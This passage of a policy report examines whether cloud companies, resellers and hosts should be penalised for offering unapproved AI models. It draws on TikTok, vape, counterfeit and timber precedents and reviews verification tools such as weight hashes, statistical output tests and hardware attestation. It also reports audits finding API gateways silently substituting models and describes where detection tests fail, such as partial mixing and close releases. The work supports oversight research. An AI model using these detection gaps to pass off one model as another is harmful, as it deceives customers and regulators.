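Some states have made compliance easier for shops by keeping their own lists of products that may be sold. In Nebraska, vapes and products containing kratom, a plant-based drug, must be certified before wholesalers or retailers may sell them. Inspectors made 1,196 visits in the first half of 2026 and found 210 violations, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America. They therefore found no violations on at least 82% of visits.

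That record is much better than one would expect from the national sales figures, but the two are hard to compare. The Nebraska count mixes vapes with kratom, and there is no figure from before the register. A maker certified by a state may also still lack FDA authorisation. The effect of a list also depends on which products are exempt. NAQC's *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation's Monitoring Tobacco Project* (2026) counted 6,957 e-cigarette products on sale nationally in the six months to March 22, 2026, and suggested that rules exempting some flavours or devices may just shift sales to those products.

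Vapes are a poor comparison for an AI model sold through a few cloud companies, because thousands of shops sell vapes, makers can change brands cheaply, and every item has to be found and removed by hand. The comparison is closer for models that many small hosts can offer under changing names.

### TikTok: sellers stopped within hours

The 2024 TikTok law is the closest precedent for penalising firms that carry another company's digital service. Congress wanted TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app, so the law barred app stores and internet hosts from helping to distribute, maintain or update it in the US until ByteDance did. A firm that broke the ban could owe up to $5,000 for every US user who had access as a result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. TikTok had about 170 million US users, so the theoretical maximum was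 $850 billion. The Supreme Court (2025) called the penalties "hefty" and upheld the law.

| Date | What the government did | What the sellers did | What ByteDance did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 18–19, 2025 | The ban took effect | Apple and Google removed the app; hosts withdrew support | Had not sold; TikTok went offline for about 14 hours |
| January 19 | President-elect Trump promised to protect the firms | Oracle, Akamai and AWS restored service; Apple and Google waited | Brought TikTok back |
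| February 13 | The Attorney General promised not to prosecute | Apple and Google restored the app | Still owned TikTok |
| April to September | Trump kept postponing enforcement | Kept carrying the app | Negotiated |
| September 25 | Trump accepted a proposed sale and allowed 120 days to complete it | Kept carrying the app | Prepared to transfer control |
| January 22, 2026 | The last delay was about to expire | Kept carrying the app | Closed the deal |

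The sellers clearly reacted to the threat of a fine. The outgoing Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Trump, but the web hosts were not confident that this protected them (Allyn and Kim, *TikTok is back online in the U.S.*, 2025). The blackout ended after Trump posted his promise online. TikTok thanked him for assuring its service providers that they would "face no penalties" (ABC News, *TikTok thanks Trump after it begins restoring service to US users*, 2025).

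The firms' return is more informative than their departure, because the law and the maximum fine were the same and only the chance of having to pay had changed. Their return is good evidence that sellers respond to expected enforcement, and that even a very large penalty has little effect once the government says it will not collect it.

Sellers also differed in how much reassurance they wanted. *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (Allyn, 2025) reports that a social media post was enough for Oracle, but Apple and Google waited almost a month for a letter from Attorney General Pam Bondi. In the meantime, new users could not download the app, and existing users could keep using it but not update it. The firms that run an online service's servers can block more of its use than the firms that distribute its software.

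The companies carried the app even though none was entirely safe from liability. The government has five years to bring a case, which extends beyond Trump's term. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) lists ten companies that received letters. In many of the letters, the department irrevocably gave up its claims. But Rozenshtein argued in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that such promises would probably not bind a later administration.

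### Did the seller penalties force the sale?

ByteDance missed the original deadline, although it had 270 days' notice and could see the penalties its distributors would face. A year later, it gave up control of TikTok's US business to a new joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together hold 45% of the venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third. ByteDance kept just under 20% and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture.

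The penalties arguably mattered. Trump had ordered ByteDance to divest in 2020, but it still owned TikTok when Congress acted four years later. Congress also threatened to penalise the firms that TikTok could not operate without. Each delay in enforcement had an end date, so ByteDance still faced the possibility of another blackout. The reported value of about $14 billion was a very low price, roughly one year of TikTok's US advertising revenue, which suggests that ByteDance was selling under pressure.

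But by then the pressure came from a negotiation between governments as much as from the law. The White House and the Chinese government agreed on the deal in principle in September 2025, Axios reported. The law allowed one extension of 90 days, and only with evidence of significant progress towards a sale. Trump instead postponed enforcement repeatedly, and in *Executive Order 14352* (2025) he promised never to penalise firms for what they had done in the meantime. The postponements taught ByteDance that it could miss a deadline without losing its distributors.

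Whether ByteDance did what Congress asked is also disputed. The law bars the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. Two investors in rival companies sued in March 2026, arguing that a licence from ByteDance breaks that rule and that the repeated delays were unlawful, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). The investors also accuse Trump of rewarding allies, since some of the new owners have close ties to him. Under the executive order, the algorithm arrangement complies with the law because the venture will control the algorithm's operation and retrain it on US data.

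The TikTok case is strong evidence that a credible penalty makes large sellers stop, but much weaker evidence that it makes a producer comply. Without the law there would probably have been no deal in January 2026. But bargaining heavily shaped the deal's terms and timing, and nobody knows what ByteDance would have done if the app stores had stayed closed to it.

TikTok technically resembles a model supplied by API. A few named companies ran the servers and could cut off service at once, and anyone could see whether they had. AWS showed the same ability when it shut off Fable 5 at Anthropic's request, though it faced no threat of a penalty. TikTok's politics were less typical, since few AI developers would have 170 million American users or a foreign government with a say in the sale. ByteDance also had to give up ownership, which is a far larger sacrifice than paying for a safety review.

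### Counterfeits and medicines: closing the merchant's account

Online sellers of counterfeit watches and unlicensed medicines depend on banks, because a website that cannot take card payments loses most of its customers. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues followed three months of spam to the websites it advertised and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks collected the money. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software. The website operators could replace a blocked web address cheaply and quickly, but to get a new merchant account they had to find a bank willing to take them on.

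That study found a weak point but did not test the effect of attacking it. *Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) came closer, following the banking arrangements of online pharmacies and counterfeit software sellers for two years while brand owners and card networks tried to cut these merchants off. A brand owner would buy something from a merchant, identify the merchant's bank from the card transaction and complain to the card network, which could press the bank to close the account.

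The banks closed accounts, which hurt the merchants. Some sellers of counterfeit software gave up. Others found a new bank or became more careful about whom they sold to, which made it harder for investigators to make test purchases. Brand owners therefore had to keep making test purchases and complaining. There was no comparison group, so some merchants may have closed for other reasons, such as police action or disputes with partners.

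Neither study measured whether anyone began operating legally. A counterfeiter could hardly have done so without abandoning the business, and an unlicensed pharmacy would have had to change its business greatly. Also, the pressure came from private card networks enforcing their own rules rather than from public fines.

An API reseller that takes cards is vulnerable to a payment cut-off, as these websites are. But a cut-off would also stop the reseller's lawful sales, which a ban on offering one model would not. Cloud companies are a closer match for the banks. In both cases a few firms handle most of the trade, and a determined seller of something illegal may still find another firm that doesn't check what is being sold.

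### Illegal timber: a duty on importers

In 2008 Congress amended the Lacey Act, a wildlife law, to ban trade in wood harvested in breach of a foreign country's laws. The ban covers importers and later buyers. Penalties depend on what a firm knew or would have known if it had taken due care, though the government can confiscate illegal wood even from an innocent owner. The EU Timber Regulation, which applied from March 2013, required the firm that first placed wood on the European market to assess and reduce the risk that the wood was illegal. Later traders only had to record their suppliers and business customers.

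Prestemon (2015), a US Forest Service economist, examined American imports of hardwood lumber and plywood from countries with a reputation for illegal logging. He found that quantities fell and prices rose after the amendments. This combination suggests a cut in supply, either because importers became more selective or because exporters' costs went up. US house-building collapsed at about the same time, but the resulting fall in demand should have pushed prices down.

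Import figures cannot show which logs were illegal or whether loggers changed their methods. Some of the wood may have gone to buyers elsewhere. *Legality Constraints* (Masiero, Pettenella and Cerutti, 2015) raised the possibility of a dual market for tropical timber, in which documented wood goes to countries with strict rules and the rest goes to countries with looser ones. If that happened, American and European importers could all obey the law without any change in which trees were cut.

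The clearest case of a producer seeking approval that helped its sellers is Indonesia, which in November 2016 became the first country to issue timber export licences under an agreement with the EU. Licensed wood counted as legal under the Timber Regulation, so European importers no longer had to investigate it. That requirement probably made the licence more valuable, but Indonesia had started building its own timber-checking system several years before the regulation applied, with support from European governments. It is therefore unclear from this case alone how much the requirement influenced Indonesia.

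Wood is not much like a model served through an API. It is hard to tell where the wood in a finished table came from, thousands of loggers supply the trade, and wood cannot be withdrawn remotely after it is sold. The licence is the useful part of the comparison, because it gave importers a document they could rely on without investigating the forest.

### When did producers go along?

The table puts the cases side by side, with the best available answer for each outcome.

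| Case | Did sellers stop? | Did producers comply? | Did trade move elsewhere? | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapes | For some targeted brands, mostly after import blocks | Some large firms, for reasons of their own | Yes, to other unauthorised brands | Many small hosts of open weights |
| TikTok | Yes, until the threat lifted | Partly, a year late and on disputed terms | Little sign of it | A foreign developer whose model runs on US clouds |
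| Card payments | Many banks closed accounts | No evidence of merchants becoming licensed | Yes, to other banks | Resellers that depend on a few suppliers |
| Timber | Importers apparently became more selective | Indonesia introduced licences | Probably, to less strict countries | Sellers that rely on a certificate of origin |

Every cut-off that worked quickly did so partly because there were few sellers. The government could shut TikTok down by deterring about a dozen companies, while the FDA faced shops all over the country. In 2023, Apple's decision alone was enough to remove ChatGPT apps from its Chinese store. But having few sellers did not guarantee a lasting result. Only a handful of banks served the spam merchants, and some merchants still found other banks.

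It also mattered that the producer was a known company. ByteDance could not rename TikTok and start again without losing the users and videos that made the app valuable, whereas a maker of disposable vapes can drop a brand within months. Most frontier developers are more like ByteDance, because customers choose their models by name and build products around them. An obscure developer whose model many firms can copy and rename is more like the vape maker.

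Expected enforcement mattered more than the size of the fine. The TikTok penalty was by far the largest, yet the web hosts resumed service within a day of Trump's promise, and Apple and Google followed once the Attorney General told them in writing that she would not prosecute. Vape shops faced much smaller fines and had even less reason to expect one. The import alert on Esco Bars involved no fine on shops, but sales fell most sharply just after it.

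The cases conflict on whether seller penalties are needed to make producers apply. JUUL and Vuse went through the FDA's review while most shops were selling illegal rival products without punishment, which suggests that direct pressure and commercial ambition can be enough to make a large company apply. Indonesia's licences suggest that a duty on buyers can help if producers have a realistic way to satisfy it. There is no sign that pressure on sellers led producers to apply where approval was practically unavailable, as for fruit-flavoured vapes, or would have destroyed the business, as for counterfeits. Seller penalties would probably not lead AI producers to apply either if the regulator rejected nearly every model or took a year to answer.

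The TikTok evidence deserves the most weight when a developer keeps its model on a few companies' servers. Those companies would very probably stop offering an unapproved model if they expected the government to fine them. A developer that earned much of its revenue through them would then have a strong reason to apply for approval, although no case cleanly shows this last step.

Open weights weaken that inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to make cloud companies keep records and enforce AI rules, and reports the objection that, with capable open-weight models, access no longer depends on a few providers. If so, a penalty would work more as it has for vapes. The government could remove a model from the hosts it noticed, but users could download another copy elsewhere.

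## What can sellers check, and what escapes them?

A fine can deter a seller from offering Alder without approval only if the seller can tell that it is offering Alder. TikTok's hosts could easily identify what they were hosting because TikTok was a single app. A model's name, however, can refer to many different files, and a firm at the end of the supply chain may see only the text a model produces. A careful seller therefore needs to know both whether a model has approval and whether the model answering its customers is the approved one.

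### Registers, fingerprints and promises

Sellers can confirm whether a model has approval by checking a public register, as long as the regulator keeps it up to date. The register has to list exact versions, because developers reuse names, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It also has to show suspensions promptly, since a model may have been suspended after a seller last checked.

A cryptographic hash can tie an entry in the register to a particular file. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the whole file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The regulator could publish the hash of each approved version without revealing anything useful about the weights. A cloud company that holds a copy could then compute its hash and compare the two.

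A developer's certificate is a digitally signed statement that a particular service runs a particular approved version. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. A contract warranty is a similar promise that lets the seller claim damages if it is untrue. As with the guaranties in drug law, its value depends on whether the seller can find the firm that made it and whether that firm can pay.

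A seller without access to the weights can also use a statistical test to compare the model's answers with those of a copy it trusts. The table shows which checks are available to three kinds of firm.

| Check | Cloud distributor holding the weights | Reseller that sees only outputs | Company renting bare servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Yes | Yes, for the version its supplier names | Only if the customer says what it is running |
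| Fingerprint of the weights | Yes | No | Only by inspecting the customer's files |
| Developer's certificate | Yes, and can compare it with the file | Yes, but must trust that it describes the model in use | Only if the customer provides one |
| Contract warranty | From the developer | From its supplier | From the customer |
| Statistical test of outputs | Yes, but seldom needed | Yes, with a trusted reference | Not normally, as it has no access to the outputs |

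A company may be able to check some of the products it sells more fully than others. AWS could check the Claude models it runs on Bedrock itself, but for the version that Anthropic operates, it would rely on what Anthropic tells it almost as much as a small reseller does.

A company that rents bare servers can check the least. Its customers load their own software and may encrypt their files, and many chose a rented server because nobody else would look inside. The company could make customers promise not to run unapproved models, but it would usually learn of a broken promise only from someone else.

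### When the model changes

A fingerprint identifies a file exactly, so even a trivial change stops it from matching. It can still miss changes that matter a great deal.

| Change | Effect on the fingerprint | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the weights in another file format | Changes | None |
| Compression, which stores the weights less precisely | Changes | Usually small |
| Fine-tuning | Changes, unless the new weights sit in a separate file | From barely noticeable to the loss of safety training |
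| Merging two models | Produces a new file with its own fingerprint | Hard to predict |
| New filter or hidden instructions | None | Possibly large |
| Automatic version update | Changes, though the name customers use may not | Whatever the developer altered |

Compression is the most common source of harmless mismatches, because it makes a model cheaper to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.8% afterwards. If approval covered only the original file, a host would need new permission for a model that hardly differed from the approved one. A developer could avoid much of this by submitting its own compressed versions along with the original, so that the register listed a fingerprint for each.

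Some forms of fine-tuning leave the original weights untouched and put the changes in a small add-on file, which the computer applies when it runs the model. The main file still matches the register, although the model may behave quite differently. A seller would have to fingerprint everything the computer loads, including the add-on and any hidden instructions, to know that the approved product was running.

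A merged model may have no single approval to check. If someone combines an approved model with an unapproved one, the result has a new fingerprint and two sets of ancestors. The FRONTIER Act extends a suspension to models derived from the suspended one, and a rule like that would cover many merged models. But a host can't work out a model's ancestry from its fingerprint. The host would need records from whoever made the model, and an anonymous uploader may not have kept any.

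Automatic updates mostly affect resellers. Developers often offer one model name that always leads to their latest version and another that is fixed to a particular release. A reseller that uses the first could switch from selling an approved model to selling an unapproved one without changing its own software. It can avoid this by using the fixed name, if its supplier doesn't change the model behind it.

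### Testing a model by its answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how an outsider could check a model without seeing its weights. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference copy and to the API, and collects several answers from each. Answers vary from one request to the next even when the model is the same, so the test compares the two collections as a whole:

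difference = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

To measure each similarity, the tester takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions where both have the same piece of text, and averages the counts. If both sets came from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the sets as within them. The tester then calculates how often a difference between these similarities at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance.

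Gao and her co-authors first tried this on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of compressed or watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text.) The test nearly always detected a switch to an entirely different model, but it detected switches between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the test prompts.

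The researchers then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that claimed to offer one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures. No single test cost more than a dollar. Compression or a faulty setting could also cause a failure, so failing does not prove that a company swapped the model, but some services differed from Meta's weights as much as another developer's model would. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and the researchers published their software so that others could repeat the work.

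Later research found that such tests miss subtle changes. Cai and colleagues trained software to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, but it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. They also tried Gao's test on services that mixed answers from an original model and its compressed version. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. Asking a model its name did not help much either, because a hidden instruction could make it give a different one.

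*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for this kind of partial substitution. It runs each answer through the claimed model's own weights and measures how surprising the text would be if that model had written it. The score for an answer is

z = S / √V

where S is how much more surprising the answer is than the model's own writing would typically be, and V is the variance one would expect in that quantity. The test first adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, such as how much randomness the host allows. It then counts the answers whose score is still above 3, and flags the service if there are more of them than an honest host would produce.

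The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that the researchers judged honest. In 13 of the 16 combinations of models and settings tried, a test with 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of catching a service that used a substitute model for 10% of its answers. Each test cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes of computing.

The test's misses matter more for an approval system than its average result. The test had the most trouble telling Qwen3.8-27B from the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one setting, it never detected the older release when that release supplied 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. Approvals would often depend on this difference, since a developer might have approval for one release and not for the next.

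The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so an ordinary reseller could use it for Qwen but not for Claude. For a closed model, the reseller would have to compare its supplier's answers with those from the developer's own API. It could not do this if the government suspended the model and the developer switched it off. To find sellers still offering a suspended model, a regulator would need to have saved a collection of the model's answers beforehand.

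### What the audits of resellers found

The largest discrepancies have come from middlemen that forward requests to other firms. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one account. They trained software to recognise 24 models from the content and structure of their answers to 55 questions. They then asked each gateway the same questions five times, for a total of 275 answers per model.

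The software recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. The figure was above 90% at four of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5 and below 50% at three, with a low of 13%. The researchers did not name the gateways. They listed silent model substitution among their findings, but in discussing these results they wrote only that gateways may have sent requests to a different model. The software might also fail to recognise GPT-5 if a gateway added its own instructions to each request, though that seems unlikely to explain a result as low as 13%.

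*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models in places where the developer does not sell them. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled another model's more than the advertised model's. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weights model.

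The team also measured its methods' error rates on six services it built, three honest and three that secretly used another model. The fingerprinting method, which looks for patterns in a model's answers and is unrelated to cryptographic fingerprints, wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. For Gao's test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. These are good results, but they come from a few models under controlled conditions.

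Even error rates this low could cause trouble if a regulator used the test to impose fines. Suppose the regulator tested 1,000 services, 20 of which were running the wrong model. With a 5% miss rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, it would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag about 29 of the 980 honest services, so most of those flagged would be innocent. A second test would clear nearly all of the 29 if the errors were random. It would not clear a host whose unusual but lawful settings caused the first alarm, because those settings would probably cause another. Statistical tests are therefore better for deciding whom to investigate than for proving a violation.

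Zhang and colleagues found a case where checking a model's identity was not enough. At all three resellers, the answers sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 84% through Google's own service. The researchers suspected that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but could not confirm it. A regulator that had approved the model based on its official performance might not consider this the same product.

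Paying more was no protection, since the price a reseller charged did not predict how far its accuracy fell short.

These findings complicate a ban on offering unapproved models. A reseller might advertise Alder, an unapproved model, but supply a cheaper approved one. Another might advertise an approved model but supply Alder. A law that punished only supply would miss the first reseller, and a law that punished only offers would miss the second. Either could also deceive an honest reseller further down the chain, who might have no practical way to find out.

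*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating what share of requests a gateway diverts to another model and identifying the likely substitute. This may be more useful than a pass-or-fail test to a regulator that wants to set fines by the number of diverted requests. The estimate is statistical, so a court would probably want the gateway's own logs before accepting it.

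### Silent updates and locked hardware

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) explains that methods for identifying a model are often designed to ignore small variations so that they can still recognise it, while change detection is meant to react to any alteration. An approved model might therefore pass an identification test even after its host had removed its safety training. A change detector would be more likely to detect the removal, but would also react to a routine software upgrade.

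In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked AI services for changes by sending each one the single letter "x" and asking for one token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service.

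The team monitored 189 services at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weights models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. The team found none in the 19 OpenAI services. The researchers had no independent record to check the results against, so they contacted several hosts. Lambda and Nebius would not discuss details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

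Such an alarm could give a reseller reason to ask its supplier for an explanation. But the method does not show what changed, and it works only where the service reveals the probabilities. The researchers tried 710 services on OpenRouter, a large routing service, and only 23% revealed them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that does not need the probabilities because it monitors ordinary text answers to a fixed set of prompts.

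Special hardware could give a reseller something much closer to a cryptographic fingerprint. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area of the processor and produce a signed record of the software and weights loaded there. The reseller can compare that record with the register, trusting the chipmaker rather than the supplier. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a small Llama model. The sealed mode cut text output by about 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. The supplier still has to set up the system and agree to share the records, which a firm secretly swapping models is unlikely to do voluntarily. A regulator could require this of large hosts.

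### Copies and channels beyond a seller's control

Even perfect checks would affect only the sellers that carried them out. Buyers could still turn to other copies of the model, hosts abroad or unauthorised resellers. These sales are the leakage in the earlier numerical example.

Open weights are the largest gap, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Customers can also choose from many hosts. *API-TAIL* examined at least 21 services for Qwen3.8-27B and 15 for Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, all available through OpenRouter. If a penalty persuaded three or four big cloud companies to drop either model, a customer could move to another host by changing a line or two of code. Someone with suitable hardware would not need a host at all, since the researchers ran both models on a single data-centre processor.

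How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If the gap were years, a customer who lost access to a powerful closed model would have to use a much weaker one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weights models had trailed the overall leaders by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate the models of 2026 and rest largely on benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of models trained with particular benchmarks in mind. Still, on either estimate, blocking a closed model would deny customers its level of ability for months rather than years, unless the law also slowed the release of comparable open models.

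Foreign hosts are less of a problem for sales to large companies, which have lawyers and would seldom risk using a banned service for convenience. Individuals and small firms have less to lose. There is little public evidence on how many customers would switch to foreign hosts after a ban, partly because few governments have banned a model already in heavy use.

Unauthorised resale is better documented, at least among researchers. Zhang and colleagues searched the published code behind papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called commercial language models, 21 used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, most of which had passed peer review. Many of the researchers worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and some other developers do not offer access. These figures show that the market is substantial but not how large it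 is in total, because they cover only people who published their code.

Penalties would be hard to apply to these sellers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. An authority could spend months identifying a service's owner, and the service might close in that time.

Unauthorised resellers of a closed model depend on a supplier that still has it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, resellers had no genuine access left to sell. They could more easily undermine a ban in one country, because they can buy access where the model is still legal. Even then, some of their customers would pay for Alder and get something else.

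### Should cloud companies watch their customers?

If sellers cannot always recognise a model, governments might ask cloud companies to verify their customers' identities instead. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such a system, modelled on banks' identity checks, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would verify customers whose computing use passed a high threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the US government. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that the checks applied to firms training frontier models but not to ordinary customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer uses and can suspend access at any time.

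Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could also verify what customers were doing and help enforce the rules. They argued that a company can often use information it already has to tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one, and how much computing the work has used. It would not need to read the customer's data or code.

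These proposals are better suited to finding an unapproved training run than an unapproved sale. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide from the company that owns them. Running a finished model can take a few chips or even one, and from the outside an approved model looks much like an unapproved one of similar size. But if a regulator found a public service offering Alder and traced it to a rented server, customer checks would help the cloud company identify who was paying for the machine.

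Download hubs, by contrast, can see the files but have too many to examine closely. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai dealt with controversial uploads. The sites used measures such as licences, restrictions on who could download a model, and automated screening. Gorwa and Veale found these useful but limited, since a model is both a file that may contain unlawful material and a tool with many possible uses. A missing approval would be easier to judge than a model's potential for harm. A hub could compare each upload's fingerprint with a list of refused or suspended models and automatically block exact copies. Altered copies would get through, and someone would have to decide whether each was close enough to the original to be banned.

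Privacy is the main objection to identifying and monitoring cloud customers. A company's computing use can reveal when it is training a new model and roughly how large the model will be, which its competitors would like to know. This is a greater concern because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models and also rent computers to rival developers. Hackers would also want the identity records, as would governments with other uses for them. A high threshold for these checks would reduce the risks by exempting most customers, but it would also exempt nearly everyone who only runs a finished model.

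The checks would burden small providers more than large ones. The largest cloud companies already verify many of their business customers and could spread the cost of further checks over billions of dollars in sales, while a small firm with a few hundred chips might have to hire staff to do them. If only one country required the checks, some customers, including harmless ones that wanted to avoid the paperwork, would move to providers abroad. A customer could also split its work among several providers to stay below the threshold at each. The providers would notice only if they shared customer information, which would make the privacy problem worse.

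## Should sellers of unapproved models be penalised, and on what terms?

A cloud company can switch a model off in minutes, but a reseller may not know which model it is selling, so the same penalty could be fair to one and harsh on the other. Most participants in the US debate have focused on what developers should do, and readers often have to infer their views on sellers from which firms they want the law to cover. Some would put duties only on developers, some would penalise sellers that ignore an order, some would hold everyone in the supply chain strictly liable, and some would have no approval requirement.

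### Duties on developers alone

Anthropic and OpenAI both support rules that apply only to developers. Anthropic's draft bill covers the largest developers. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly outside audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The law places no duties on ordinary business users, though National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that it will change their contracts with suppliers. Both companies rely on distributors, so they have little reason to want a law that makes distributors cautious.

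Safety organisations want stricter rules but aim them at the same firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They did not ask for penalties on cloud companies or hosts. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also backed the AI Kill Switch Act, saying that advanced models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). But a developer's off switch may not work on a copy that a cloud company runs.

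Williams and colleagues, who studied firms that modify other firms' models, argue for starting with developers. They recommend that governments first issue voluntary guidance and require the original developer to plan for risky modifications, and that they regulate modifiers only if harm continues. A modifier would then have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think the risk unacceptable. It would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that it had reduced the risk.

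Under this proposal, a host that deliberately removed Alder's safety training would have duties, but a firm that used Alder unaltered would not. Williams and colleagues left model hubs and hosting companies to future research.

They gave three main reasons for restraint. First, there are many modifiers. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models alone grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Second, many modifiers are small, and compliance costs could drive them out of the market. Third, modifiers often know little about how the original developer built the model. These reasons carry less weight for sellers whose only duty is to check whether Alder has approval, since that takes no safety expertise.

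Williams and colleagues described two weaknesses in regulating only the original developer. The regulator cannot act directly against another firm that creates the risk, and a developer might use a subsidiary to do what the law forbids it to do itself. A developer could similarly leave the sale of an unapproved model to a separate company.

### Penalties for ignoring an order

A middle position would bind sellers once they know that a model is off the market. Heim and his co-authors' proposals for cloud oversight could support it. *Beyond Training* points out that companies that rent out computers for training also run finished models, so the proposed record-keeping duties could in principle cover that work too. The FRONTIER Act's clause on outsiders with actual notice is a narrow version of this position.

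*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, so that the firm controlling a layer can be held liable for failures in it. Applied to suspensions, this would make AWS responsible for the Claude copies in its own accounts and Anthropic responsible for those on Anthropic's servers, so each firm would be responsible for copies it could switch off. But a firm can control a machine without knowing what runs on it, as companies that rent out bare servers do.

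Hugging Face says it champions "responsible openness" and invests in platform safeguards. This position seems compatible with removing a named file after an official notice, but much less compatible with a duty to vet every upload.

### Strict liability for everyone who offers the model

Strict liability for merely offering an unapproved model has clear precedents in vaping and pesticide law but less clear support in AI policy. The closest US proposal is a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers would face strict liability for harm their systems cause. A deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would count as a developer and could be jointly liable with the original developer.

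But Blackburn's draft is about compensating victims. It would not fine a cloud company for offering an unapproved model that had harmed nobody, and a reseller that did not modify the model would not count as its developer.

The main argument for strict liability is that the government does not have to prove what a seller knew, so sellers gain nothing by staying ignorant. Strict liability suits a vape shop, which can check its products against a public list, but not a reseller that sees only a model's answers.

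### No approval, so no offence

Sellers can be penalised for offering unapproved models only if the law requires approval. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued, in comments on the website of the advocacy group Encode, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. In her view, barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the time when only the companies have access. Her argument suggests that penalising sellers would enforce a rule aimed at the wrong stage. But a law can cover both internal use and release, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would.

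Others object on free speech grounds. The First Amendment generally forbids "prior restraint", which means requiring government permission before someone speaks or publishes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI, yet concludes that restricting open release or API access would be a prior restraint. However, US courts have accepted some permission systems where officials follow clear standards, decide quickly and must justify a refusal before a judge.

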